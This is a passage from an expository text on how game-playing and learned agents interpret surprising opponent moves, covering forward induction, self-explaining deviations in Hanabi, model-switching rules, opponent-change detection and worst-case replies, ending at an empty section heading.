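In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) set out what a player must assume to make these inferences. A player strongly believes a statement if she is certain of it when the game starts and remains certain as long as it is consistent with what she has observed. They compare such a belief to a working hypothesis.

A game much like the entry example illustrates the idea. The agent starts with two hypotheses, that the opponent is rational and that the opponent expects the reply r. An entry is compatible with either one alone, since a rational opponent might expect l and play L, and an opponent that expects r might enter irrationally. But if both are true, the opponent plays Out, so after an entry the agent has to drop at least one of them.

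An agent with a strong belief in the opponent's rationality drops the hypothesis that the opponent expected r, and concludes that the opponent played L. An agent that treats the entry as a slip keeps that hypothesis and accepts that the opponent didn't act rationally for one move. Logic allows both readings, but the agent can use evidence to choose between them. If opponents rarely make errors and have had little chance to learn how the agent replies, it makes more sense to doubt that the opponent expected r than to doubt that it acted rationally.

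The inference also depends on which opponents the agent considers possible. Battigalli and Siniscalchi change their example so that, in the players' model, every rational version of the first player expects r, the reply that makes entry unprofitable. If the first player enters anyway, the second player must conclude that the first is irrational. Strong belief in rationality then no longer restricts the second player's beliefs, and staying out remains a possible outcome. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this problem by using models that contain every possible belief. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, work out what strong belief in rationality implies in models that contain fewer beliefs. A trained agent's model will usually be restricted in this way. If every training opponent that maximized its payoff expected r, the agent has had no reason to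 associate entry with a rational opponent.

Some moves are consistent with the player who made them being rational, but not with stronger assumptions, such as that she also believes her opponent is rational. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes the usual rule, which is that players explain a move by the highest degree of strategic sophistication consistent with it. If a move refutes the strongest assumption, a player adopts the next strongest and keeps it until another move refutes it. David Pearce introduced the resulting solution concept in 1984 as extensive-form rationalizability, and recent work such as *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) calls it strong rationalizability.

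### Self-explaining deviations

In *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022) developed a counterpart for trained agents that share a team payoff. They begin with a real emergency call in which the caller asked for a pizza and kept asking after the dispatcher said it was the wrong number. Because the request made no sense as an ordinary call, the dispatcher worked out that the caller was reporting domestic violence and couldn't speak freely.

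Their main toy game, trampoline-tiger, has the same structure. Alice stands on a balcony and sees whether a lever next to Bob would release a trampoline or a tiger. Bob can't see which. Alice may jump, and Bob, who sees whether she jumps, may pull the lever. The fall kills Alice unless Bob releases a trampoline, and a tiger would eat Bob. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But Alice would never choose to jump if there were a tiger. If she jumps, Bob can infer that there is a trampoline and pull the lever.

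The formal definition starts from a blueprint π that both players know. Let b be the belief that they share on the basis of public information, s Alice's private information, and q the expected future payoff. A pair of actions, a₁ for Alice and a₂ for Bob, is a self-explaining deviation if:

- q(b, s, a₁, a₂) ≥ q(b, s), so the pair is at least as good as following the blueprint, given what Alice knows.
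- P(a₁ given π, b) ≤ ε, so Alice's action has zero or very low probability under the blueprint.
- Bob chooses a₂ by a rule f(b, a₁), which uses only the shared belief and Alice's action.

The third condition lets Alice predict Bob's response without knowing his private information. It also excludes cases in which Bob would have to use that information.

Their algorithm is called IMPROVISED, short for "improvement maximizing self-explaining deviations". It works as follows:

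1. Sample many private situations that Alice could be in, according to the shared belief. In each one, estimate the payoff from following the blueprint by simulating the rest of the game.
2. List the actions that the blueprint would almost never choose in any of these situations. Only these can serve as deviations.
3. Pair each listed action with each response by Bob. In every sampled situation, simulate the pair and record its payoff or the blueprint's payoff, whichever is higher. Average the results to give the pair a score.
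4. For each of Alice's actions, predict that Bob will mostly choose the responses with the highest scores.
5. Alice now uses her real private information to estimate what each deviation would earn against Bob's predicted response. She deviates if the best one beats the blueprint by a set margin, and otherwise follows the blueprint.
6. If Bob sees an action from the list, he computes the same scores and responds accordingly. Otherwise he follows the blueprint.

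Step 3 uses forward induction, because taking the higher payoff amounts to assuming that Alice deviates only when it helps. In trampoline-tiger, suppose the chance of a trampoline is 0.1 and a safe landing earns 1. The plan where Alice jumps and Bob pulls the lever then scores 1 with a trampoline and 0 with a tiger, because Alice would stay put if she saw a tiger. Its average is 0.1. Jumping without pulling scores 0, so Bob should pull. If he instead assumed that Alice jumps regardless of what she sees, he would expect a tiger nine times in ten and would not pull.

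In the experiments, IMPROVISED found the best policy in every run. Hu and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with MAPPO and QMIX, two standard algorithms for teams. Only 2 of 20 MAPPO runs found the best policy within 500,000 steps, and none of the 24 QMIX runs, each with different settings, found it. The rest settled on avoiding the danger, probably because Alice initially jumps as often with a tiger as with a trampoline, so Bob learns not to pull, and then Alice learns not to jump. The setup favours IMPROVISED because it started with a blueprint and a simulator and searched directly for the kind of joint deviation the game requires.

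### Finesses in Hanabi

Skilled Hanabi players use a self-explaining deviation called a finesse. Player 1 gives player 3 a hint that, under the team's conventions, means "play this card", although the card can't be played yet. Player 2 has just drawn the card that must come first but can't see it, because Hanabi players never see their own cards. Player 2 realizes that the hint would be a serious mistake unless the new card is the missing one, and plays it blind. Player 3 can then play the hinted card, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

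Hu and colleagues first tested whether trained agents would at least do player 3's part in a finesse. In 1,000 three-player games for each agent, they found situations where one was possible, forced players 1 and 2 to carry it out, and checked whether player 3 played the right card.

| How the agent was trained | Possible finesses | Share completed by player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoder, a self-play method | 1,375 | 43% |
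| Other-play, which discourages arbitrary conventions | 1,537 | 33% |
| Off-belief learning, which avoids reading conventions into moves | 1,100 | 32% |
| Imitation of human games | 1,376 | 86% |

The imitation agent usually interpreted the hint correctly, but when choosing its own moves, it began a finesse in only one of the 1,183 situations where player 3 would have done its part. The other three agents never began one.

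Hu and colleagues then picked 200 of those 1,183 situations at random and used the imitation agent as the blueprint. IMPROVISED carried out 51 finesses when it scored responses by expected points, and 62 when it scored them by the probability of improving on the blueprint. SPARTA, the search method that assumes the partner follows the blueprint, carried out 15. In 100 full games, IMPROVISED carried out 29 finesses and SPARTA 3, although expert humans would have used many more.

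These 2022 results show that search can produce this kind of move, but the test was fairly narrow. Both methods could consider only hints to player 3 and card plays by player 2, where finesses occur. A full game took IMPROVISED 10 to 12 hours on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors, so the two players shared one computed response rule to save time. In the 200 selected situations, each player computed the rule separately, which is a fairer test of whether they can understand each other.

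The average score in full games rose from 17.8 to 23.54. Finesses occurred only about 0.3 times per game, so most of this gain probably came from other deviations, which Hu and colleagues say may be hard for people to interpret.

### When an odd move is not a message

This view assumes both sides know what normal play would have been. Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion treats a departure as "a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium". But an opponent that never learned the equilibrium isn't trying to break it. Likewise, if Alice's blueprint includes a move that Bob's doesn't, Bob will look for a hidden meaning when she plays it routinely.

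Copies of one program can satisfy this assumption. The argument in the entry example requires weaker assumptions than the one about breakfast, because R is worse than Out whatever the opponent expects. The agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs and be confident that the opponent is rational, but the two don't need to share an equilibrium. Even rationality can be too much to assume of a trained opponent. For example, the runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments fell over, but its fall wasn't a deliberate message.

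A move can also have more than one sensible meaning. If R gave the opponent 3 when the agent answers r, both ways of entering could beat Out, and forward induction would no longer favour L. IMPROVISED handles near-ties by predicting that Bob might choose any of the responses with similar scores. Alice then deviates only if the expected result is still good enough. This avoids some misunderstandings, but Alice has to give up deviations whose meaning Bob can't identify.

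Genuine mistakes are a further problem. If Alice falls off the balcony by accident, there is a tiger nine times in ten, yet Bob pulls the lever. IMPROVISED makes no allowance for such accidents when it scores Bob's responses. An agent that has estimates of both kinds of entry can weigh them. Suppose the opponent deliberately enters through L in a fraction d of rounds and slips in a fraction m, equally often into L and R. Then

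p = (d + m/2) / (d + m),

which is above 2/3 when d is more than half of m. If every slip leads to R, d has to be more than twice m. In the first case, l can therefore be the right reply even when most entries are mistakes.

A hostile opponent can exploit an agent that infers too much. Suppose R actually gives the opponent 4 when the agent answers l, but the agent still thinks it gives 1. If the opponent enters and plays R, the agent infers L from the entry and answers l, so the agent gets 0 and the opponent gets 4. Self-explaining deviations avoid this danger only because the players share a payoff and have no reason to deceive each other.

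The usual safeguard is to trust a message only if a sender would lose more than it gained by faking it. In the breakfast game, a weak sender gives up 1 in enjoyment by drinking beer but gains 2 by avoiding a duel, so faking strength is worthwhile. If it valued quiche at 3, it would rather eat quiche and fight. Text takes almost no effort to write, so a language-model agent negotiating a purchase should be wary of a supplier that suddenly reopens a settled price and hints at a shortage. The hint would be more credible if the supplier also gave up something it would want to keep if there were no shortage.

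### A player who has already left the theory

The economists Ken Binmore and Philip Reny raised a more basic difficulty, often called the backward-induction paradox. It is easiest to see in games where two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Battigalli and Siniscalchi discuss two such games, a version of the centipede game and one of Reny's.

| How the game ends | Centipede: payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Reny's game: payoffs to players 1 and 2 |
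|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 2, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Nobody stops | 5, 3 | 4, 0 |

In the centipede game, player 2 would stop at move 4, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. Player 1 would therefore stop at move 3, player 2 at move 2, and player 1 at move 1. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves the players with payoffs of 1 and 0.

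Suppose player 1 passes at move 1. Player 2's reason for stopping next is that a rational player 1 would stop at move 3, but a player 1 who was rational in that sense would already have stopped. Binmore and Reny argued that we can't simply keep assuming a player is rational after that player has departed from the theory. Player 2 gets 2 by stopping and either 1 or 4 by passing, so passing is better if the chance that player 1 passes again is above 1/3. If player 2 reasons like this, a rational player 1 might depart from the theory on purpose by passing at move 1, since stopping at move 3 then earns 3 instead of 1.

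Forward induction is one way to interpret the pass, but it can contradict backward induction. In Reny's game, player 1 gets 3 by stopping at once and at most 2 by passing and then stopping at move 3. A rational player 1 who passes must therefore plan to pass again, hoping for 4. Player 2 should then pass too and stop at move 4 for a payoff of 3, whereas under backward induction she would stop immediately for 2. Either way, player 1 does best by stopping at move 1, so normal play never reveals which theory player 2 follows.

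The two methods give the same result in the centipede. Player 2 assumes player 1 is as sophisticated as the pass allows, expects player 1 to stop at move 3, and so stops at move 2. Battigalli and Siniscalchi warn that this reasoning involves strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs, and they leave users to judge whether those assumptions fit a given case. If player 1 is a program that passes two times in three regardless of the payoffs, player 2 would average 3 by passing, but this reasoning leads her to stop and take 2.

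## Third view: treat it as a sign that the agent's model is wrong

If a program passes two times in three regardless of the payoffs, a pass surprises player 2 only because her model of the program is wrong, not because the program made a mistake or is sending a message. For a learned agent, a wrong model is often the most likely explanation of a very improbable observation, because the agent's probabilities come from training that may not have included anyone like its current opponent.

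An unexpected move can be strong evidence that the agent's model is wrong. As a rough example, suppose the model gives entry a probability of one in a million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model doesn't fit this opponent, and that opponents it doesn't fit enter in one round out of ten. After an entry, the model is about 1,000 times as likely to be wrong as right. The evidence is weaker if the model left out ordinary slips. If opponents who otherwise fit the model enter by mistake once in a thousand rounds, an entry is about equally likely to be a slip or a sign that the model doesn't fit.

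An agent that rejects its model still has to reply to the entry, so it needs another model.

### Rejecting one model and choosing another

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a rule for this, called the hypothesis-testing model. The agent starts with several models, each of which assigns probabilities to everything that might happen. It also has a threshold between 0 and 1 and a "prior over priors", which gives each model a weight according to how plausible it seems. The rule has four steps:

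1. Act on the model with the largest weight and ignore the others.
2. When new information arrives, look up the probability that this model gave it. If the probability is above the threshold, keep the model and update it by Bayes' rule.
3. Otherwise, multiply every model's weight by the probability that the model gave the information, and choose the model with the largest product.
4. Update the chosen model by Bayes' rule and act on it.

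Suppose the agent in the entry example has three models of its opponent. In the main model, the opponent always stays out. In the second, the opponent is careless and enters one time in ten, choosing L and R equally often. In the third, the opponent is an outsider that was trained elsewhere against agents that answer l, and it always plays L.

| Model | Weight | Probability of entry | Product | p after entry |
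|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Careless opponent | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Outsider | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

After an entry, the agent rejects the main model at any threshold. The outsider model has the largest product of starting weight and probability of entry, so the agent sets p = 1 and answers l. The careless-opponent model started with four times the outsider model's weight, but the outsider model assigned entry ten times the probability.

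An ordinary Bayesian agent would average the two surviving models instead of choosing one. Its belief would be p = (0.004 + 0.02) / 0.028, or about 0.86, so it would also answer l. The two agents would answer differently if the outsider's weight were only 0.006. The careless-opponent model would then have the larger product, 0.008 against 0.006, so the hypothesis-testing agent would set p = 1/2 and answer r. The Bayesian agent would get p = 0.71 and answer l. If the weights are right, l earns 0.71 on average and r earns 0.57, so choosing a single model lowers the agent's average payoff.

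Ortoleva concedes that using one model looks irrational, but argues that considering many models takes effort and that simpler theories can predict better because they don't overfit the data. Using one model is also more practical for trained agents, because before deployment a designer can train a good response to each model much more easily than to every possible mixture of models.

When the main model fails the test, the agent compares all its models again, including the one that failed, and may keep it. If the main model had given entry a probability of 5% and the threshold were 10%, the model would fail the test. But its product would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, the largest of the three, so the agent would keep it.

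Ortoleva derives the rule from axioms about choice. The usual axiom behind Bayes' rule, dynamic consistency, concerns two plans that differ only if some event occurs. An agent that prefers one of them beforehand must still prefer it after learning that the event occurred. Ortoleva replaces this with dynamic coherence. If learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, then it must have the same preferences whichever of the three it learns. This axiom lets the agent reverse a plan after a surprise. It also restricts beliefs after events of probability zero, which dynamic consistency leaves unrestricted. An agent that satisfies both axioms follows Bayes' rule wherever it applies and changes models only after events it thought impossible.

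### Ranking the alternatives in advance

Roger Myerson proposed an older solution in 1986. In his conditional probability systems, an agent has beliefs ready for every event, including those with probability zero. The beliefs must satisfy

P(G given E) = P(G given F) × P(F given E)

whenever G is part of F and F is part of E. If F has positive probability given E, this is Bayes' rule. The condition still allows any p after an entry that the agent thought impossible, but it does connect one surprise to another. Suppose there were a third way to enter, M, and the agent's beliefs after entry were 0.6 for L, 0.2 for R and 0.2 for M. If it learned that the opponent had entered but not by M, it would have to keep L three times as likely as R, so p would be 0.75.

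In *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) prove that every conditional probability system amounts to a ranked list of models. The agent uses the first model on the list that gives the observation a positive probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Wilson had suggested this reading of their sequential equilibrium, in which a surprised player turns to the second most likely hypothesis, then the third.

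In the entry example, ranking the models by weight puts the careless opponent before the outsider. The careless model allows entry, so the agent stops at that model, sets p = 1/2 and answers r, whereas Ortoleva's rule led to l. With a ranked list, how well a model predicted the surprise doesn't matter as long as the model allowed it.

Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of zero reproduces any ranked list if the weights fall steeply enough from one model to the next. Here, the outsider's weight would have to be below 0.008. With flatter weights, the rule can produce beliefs that violate Myerson's condition. Dominiak and colleagues give the example of a coin that should land heads or tails. In a second model, it lands on its edge, on the normal part with probability 7/8 and on a worn part with probability 1/8. In a third, it lands on one of two marked spots. The models' weights are 1/2, 1/3 and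 1/6. An agent that learns only that the coin showed neither face chooses the edge model and considers the marked spots impossible. If it learns instead that the coin landed on the worn edge or a marked spot, the edge model scores 1/3 × 1/8, or about 0.04, and the marked-spot model scores 0.17. The agent is now certain of a marked spot, although the extra information ruled out only the normal edge.

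Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, describe belief change in a third way. Of all the beliefs that fit the new information, the agent adopts the one closest to its old belief, by its own measure of distance. They prove that this can produce the same behaviour as Ortoleva's rule, with Myerson's systems as a special case. The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of weights. Suppose the agent's old belief was 0.90 for Out, 0.08 for L and 0.02 for R. Some distances lead to Bayes' rule, which gives p = 0.8 after entry and the reply l. Straight-line distance divides the 0.90 equally between L and R, which gives p = 0.53 and the reply r.

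### Events that no model contains

Ortoleva's rule needs at least one model that gives the observation a positive probability, so it can't help an agent that sees something none of its models describes.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends Bayes' rule to some of these cases. A patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that the tests rule out one of them. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, then updates as usual. If he divides it equally, the probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. However he divides it, A stays twice as likely as B, and neither becomes less likely than before.

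Similarly, suppose an agent has p = 0.6 after an entry and then learns that R comes in two versions, one of which is impossible. Its new p can be anything from 0.6 to 1, depending on how it divides R's probability between the two versions, so either reply could be right.

The extended rule restricts beliefs less when the discovery has little to do with what the agent had already considered. Suppose the agent had never considered who owned its opponent, and then learns that the opponent has a new owner. Opponents that play L and opponents that play R could both have new owners, so p can change to almost any value. If the agent gave entry probability zero, as in (Out, r), and then discovers a third way to enter, Piermont's rule places no restriction on its new beliefs.

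### Testing whether any model is right

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work with partners it has never met, without agreeing on conventions beforehand. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a common approach, the type-based method. The designer lists several types, each a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to learn which type it faces. Each type covers every possible history, so the agent always has a prediction, even for situations that nobody has observed. Albrecht and colleagues find that the initial probabilities of the types can affect long-run payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

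The updated beliefs show only which type fits best, and that type may still be wrong, as it was for the agent that lost every round to an opponent alternating between L and R.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a test that an agent can run during play. The hypothesis under test can be a single type or the agent's current mixture of types. The test works as follows:

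1. At each step, record the other player's action and draw an imaginary action from the hypothesis's prediction for that step.
2. Score the real and imaginary sequences by how well they fit the hypothesis. One score divides the probability of each action by that of the likeliest action, then takes the average.
3. Draw more imaginary sequences, 50 in the main experiments, to learn how much scores vary when the hypothesis is true.
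4. Reject the hypothesis if the real score is too unusual, at a significance level of 0.01.

Against the alternating opponent, the real moves would score 0.61 on average, while moves drawn from the agent's own predictions would score 0.93. The test would therefore detect an error that Bayesian updating never corrects, and would do so quickly, because the agent's mixture assigns only a 0.6% probability to R in rounds 2, 4 and 6.

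Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on players that acted at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps and gave the agent a correct hypothesis in half of them. With suitable scores, the test was right at close to 100% of steps, whether the players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds. With a score that compared only overall frequencies, the test nearly always failed to detect wrong hypotheses, because all these random players use each action about equally often in the long run.

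The results were worse for players that react to each other. In 78 games with two actions per player, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the test uses only the evidence that the agent's own behaviour produces. If the agent in the entry example always answers r, it never sees how the opponent reacts to l, so it can't reject a hypothesis that is wrong only about that reaction. Accuracy improved when the agent acted at random, but it remained fairly low against neural-network players. Acting at random also lowers the agent's payoff whenever the random action is a poor one.

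### Opponents that switch strategy

An opponent may fit one model for a while and then change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes several ways to detect such a change. One method compares models of the opponent and, if they differ by more than a threshold, discards them and starts learning again with random exploration. Another, DriftER, monitors how often its predictions fail and is guaranteed to detect a switch with high probability. BPR+ detects a switch when its results get worse, and stores its old models in case the opponent returns to an earlier strategy.

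Waiting for worse results takes time, and some tasks give no regular feedback. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) therefore detects policy changes from the opponent's actions alone. Its program has a bank of possible opponent policies and a response trained against each. After each action, the program adds 1 − x to a running error, where x is the probability the assumed policy gave that action. It also reduces the error over time, so that ordinary randomness doesn't build up a large error when the opponent is still following the assumed policy. If the error passes a threshold, the program switches to the most probable policy in the bank and plays the matching response. Mridul and colleagues report that it did better than agents trained by a standard policy-gradient method in a predator-and-prey game where opponents changed policy suddenly.

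Mridul and colleagues set the rate of reduction by assuming that an opponent that has left the assumed policy is equally likely to take any action. This assumption can hide a switch to another policy. If the assumed policy plays L with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4, an opponent that follows it produces an average error of 0.48 per step. An opponent that switches to always playing L produces an average error of only 0.4, so it appears to follow the assumed policy more closely than before. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test could detect this switch, because it also rejects a hypothesis when the moves fit it too well.

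Opponents may also be trying to predict the agent. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) presents Bayes-ToMoP, a method for this case. When opponents kept each fixed strategy for 200 episodes, both Bayes-ToMoP and a simpler method identified the strategies quickly and accurately. Only Bayes-ToMoP could quickly identify opponents that were modelling the agent.

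These experiments assume that every opponent policy comes from a library the agent already has. Mridul and colleagues' program also chooses from a fixed bank, and Kang's 2026 theorem about language models assumes a finite list of opponent strategies. An agent with such a list can notice that an unfamiliar opponent doesn't match its current model, but it may then switch to another model that is also wrong.

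### The price of inconsistency

An agent that breaks Bayes' rule when it changes models can be exploited with a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the agent initially gives entry a 5% chance, with L and R equally likely. If entry occurs, it switches to a model in which L has probability 0.8. Someone who knows this can offer the agent three bets that each look fair to it at the time.

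| Bet | If Out | If L | If R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play, on R against L | $0 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Before play, on entry | −$1.50 | +$28.50 | +$28.50 |
| After entry, on L against R | $0 | +$20 | −$80 |
| Total | −$1.50 | −$1.50 | −$1.50 |

Weinstein (2010) proves in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that such losses are small if switches are rare. The agent's certain loss can't exceed the probability its initial model gives to ever switching, multiplied by the most it could win or lose on bets made after a switch. In the example, the limit is 5% of $80, or $4.

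This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of being able to abandon a bad model. An agent could avoid it by including every possible pattern in its prior, but Weinstein points out that this is impractical and that the most general version isn't computable.

Neither the bound nor Ortoleva's axioms determine where to set the threshold. Weinstein objects that the axioms allow thresholds arbitrarily close to 1, and that the weights can then be chosen to justify almost any change of belief. A designer has to choose the threshold by comparing the harm of abandoning a good model with the harm of keeping a bad one.

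### False alarms in long interactions

Even with a low threshold, an agent will switch often if it applies the threshold to the probability of its whole history. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a negligible probability, so an agent that rejected its model after every improbable sequence would always reject it. Testing each round separately still produces false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct model and the tests are independent, the agent has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 rounds.

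Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test got near-perfect scores in their experiments, but those scores measured the share of steps at which its verdict was right. A test could score 99% on this measure and still reject a correct hypothesis at some point in every interaction. Such a rejection does little harm if the agent can reverse it at the next step, but a lot if the first rejection makes the agent discard what it has learned.

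Weinstein's solution is to limit the total chance of rejecting a correct model. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it decides in advance what further evidence would make it switch models, calculates how likely that evidence is under its current model, and subtracts that probability from a fixed budget. For example, an agent that thinks L and R are equally likely might see L, R, L, R and suspect alternation. It could decide to switch if the next eight entries continue the pattern. The current model gives this a probability of 1 in 256, so the plan uses about 0.4 percentage points of a 5% budget. If the pattern breaks, the agent keeps its model and has about 4.6 points left for later suspicions. Weinstein proves that an agent that stays within this budget on every possible history has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a correct model, even if it doesn't list all its suspicions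 in advance.

### Updating more slowly

Changing models suddenly isn't the only alternative to Bayes' rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, whose latest version dates from October 2025, study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The fraction γ shrinks with the number of observations n, for instance as 1/n. If none of its models is right, a Bayesian agent eventually becomes certain of the single model that predicts best. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the slower agent's predictions instead approach those of the best mixture of models.

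The difference can change the reply to entry. Suppose the agent has two models of an entrant, one that plays L with probability 0.9 and one that plays L with probability 0.1. The real opponent enters every round and plays L at random 60% of the time. The Bayesian agent becomes certain of the 0.9 model and answers l, which earns 0.6 per round. The slower agent settles on a weight of 0.625 for the 0.9 model, which gives p = 0.6, so it answers r and earns 0.8 per round.

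Slower updating can also do worse than Bayesian updating. In one of Bervoets and colleagues' examples, a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state. If the agent's model puts this frequency at 1/10 in the true state and 9/10 in the other, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slower agent gives the true state a probability of 7/24. If the two frequencies in the model are swapped, the Bayesian agent becomes certain of the true state, while the slower agent gives it a probability of only 17/24.

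These results only partly support the view that a surprised agent should change its model. They show that Bayes' rule can work poorly when every model is wrong, but the remedy is to react less to each observation, whereas Ortoleva's agent reacts more. When Bervoets and colleagues simulated an agent that overreacted, its beliefs swung wildly and didn't settle. Bervoets and colleagues also assume that every model gives every observation a positive probability, so their rule can't handle an entry that all the models exclude. The rule may still help an agent detect that its models are wrong. If one of two models were right, its weight would approach 1, so weights that settle at 0.625 and 0.375 suggest that neither is right. Bervoets and colleagues propose a test based on this but leave its calibration to later work.

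### Switches that the opponent triggers

Weinstein's 5% is the agent's own estimate of how often it will switch, but an opponent that knows the agent's rule can trigger the switch every time. In the betting example, an opponent that controls entry can leave out the bet on entry, enter, and win $30 from the other two bets. The bound still holds, because the agent would have lost nothing if the opponent had stayed out, but the agent still loses the $30. Capping what the agent can stake after a switch protects it better here than a low estimate of how often it will switch.

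The opponent can gain in a similar way in the entry game. Suppose the agent answers r until it has seen three entries in a row, then adopts the outsider model and answers l. An opponent that would otherwise have stayed out can pretend to be an outsider by playing L. It earns 0 instead of 2 in each of the first three rounds, then 3 instead of 2 in every later round. Compared with staying out, it breaks even after nine rounds and is 91 points ahead after 100. The agent's new model predicts the opponent correctly, but the agent earns 1 per round instead of the 2 it got when the opponent stayed out.

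If the agent requires more entries before it switches, the opponent loses more by pretending. With ten entries, the opponent needs 30 rounds to break even. But against a real outsider, the agent then answers r and earns nothing for ten rounds instead of three. A punishment fixed in advance could remove the incentive to pretend, but only if the agent kept answering r after its evidence favoured l.

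## Fourth view: choose a response that holds up however the situation arose

Equal trembles imply p = 1/2, forward induction implies p = 1, and an agent that changes its model uses whatever value the new model implies. If the agent can't justify any of these values, its reply shouldn't depend on one. It can look for a reply that does well enough whether the opponent played L or R.

### Optimal under every consistent belief

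A sequential equilibrium needs only one consistent belief under which each player's plan is optimal. Milchtaich proposes a stricter concept, agnostic sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be optimal under every consistent belief.

Milchtaich starts from the possible explanations of a surprise. A set of deviations explains why play reached an information set if those deviations, with everyone otherwise following their strategies, would lead there with positive probability. The explanation is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. In the earlier case with actions d and e, player 1's deviation alone explains why player 3 has to move, so Milchtaich ignores the explanation in which player 2 also deviated. An explanation with two deviations is still minimal if neither would be enough alone, even when another explanation needs only one.

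Each minimal explanation gives one belief, calculated by Bayes' rule with the deviations taken as certain. A set of strategies passes the test if, under every one of these beliefs, no player could gain by changing an action at any information set.

(Out, r) fails the test because no single response is optimal under both minimal explanations of entry, L and R. If the opponent played L, then p = 1 and r isn't optimal. If the opponent played R, then p = 0 and l isn't optimal. Mixing l and r isn't optimal in either case. (L, l) passes because p can only be 1 there, and l is optimal at p = 1. The test therefore selects the same equilibrium as forward induction, although it requires no assumption about what the opponent intended.

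Milchtaich proves that a set of strategies passes the test exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every fully consistent belief. Any such belief at an information set is a weighted average of the beliefs from the minimal explanations, and an action that is best under each of those beliefs is also best under their average. Checking p = 0 and p = 1 therefore covers every value in between and doesn't require constructing a sequence of trembles.

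Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Suppose the opponent's payoff from Out is 4 instead of 2. The opponent then always stays out, and no plan for the agent is optimal at both p = 0 and p = 1. Milchtaich therefore lets a solution contain a set of strategies for each player. The solution may exclude a strategy only if some strategy it keeps does at least as well at every information set, against all the other strategies it keeps and under every belief from a minimal explanation. In the modified game, one such solution has the opponent stay out and does not specify the agent's reply.

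Leaving replies open can still produce precise predictions. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. A seller knows which and names a price for the information. The buyer can pay, or refuse and open one box. Standard equilibrium concepts allow the seller to earn any amount from 0 to 50 cents. In an equilibrium where the seller earns 20 cents, for instance, the buyer would refuse a price of 40 cents and open the blue box, believing that this price means the dollar is there. It is just as consistent to believe that the price means the dollar is in the yellow box, in which case the buyer would get nothing by opening the blue box and 60 cents by paying. When the buyer can't rely on either belief, the only amount the seller can earn is 50 cents.

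These beliefs depend on the shape of the game tree and ignore payoffs, which can make the test too strict. Both equilibria of the beer and quiche game fail it. If the receiver also applies the intuitive criterion, the beer equilibrium passes, because the receiver no longer has to allow for a strong sender who chose quiche. Excluding beliefs makes the agnostic test easier to pass, although it makes the conditions for a sequential equilibrium harder to meet.

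The larger difficulty for someone building an agent is that leaving the reply open doesn't help once an opponent has entered, because the agent still has to choose one.

### The best worst case

Suppose the agent answers l with probability q. On average, it earns q if the opponent played L and 2(1 − q) if the opponent played R. The smaller of these amounts is largest when the two are equal, at q = 2/3, which guarantees the agent an average of 2/3. Always answering l, or always answering r, earns 0 against one of the two moves.

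The mixture provides this protection but gives up a third of a unit at p = 1, where l would earn 1, and at p = 1/2, where r would earn 1. At any p except 2/3, one of the two plain replies beats the mixture, so an agent that trusts its belief has no reason to randomize. Other cautious rules give different answers. For example, an agent that minimizes its largest possible regret would play l only a third of the time.

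The worst-case reply also affects who enters. At q = 2/3, the opponent is indifferent between L and Out. Reducing q to 0.65 lowers the agent's guaranteed payoff by less than 0.02 and makes Out strictly better for an opponent that knows the policy. The payoffs happen to allow this. If the opponent's payoff from Out were 1.5, L would be better than Out whenever q exceeded 1/2, and the worst-case reply would attract entrants.

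### A bet that the blueprint does not contain

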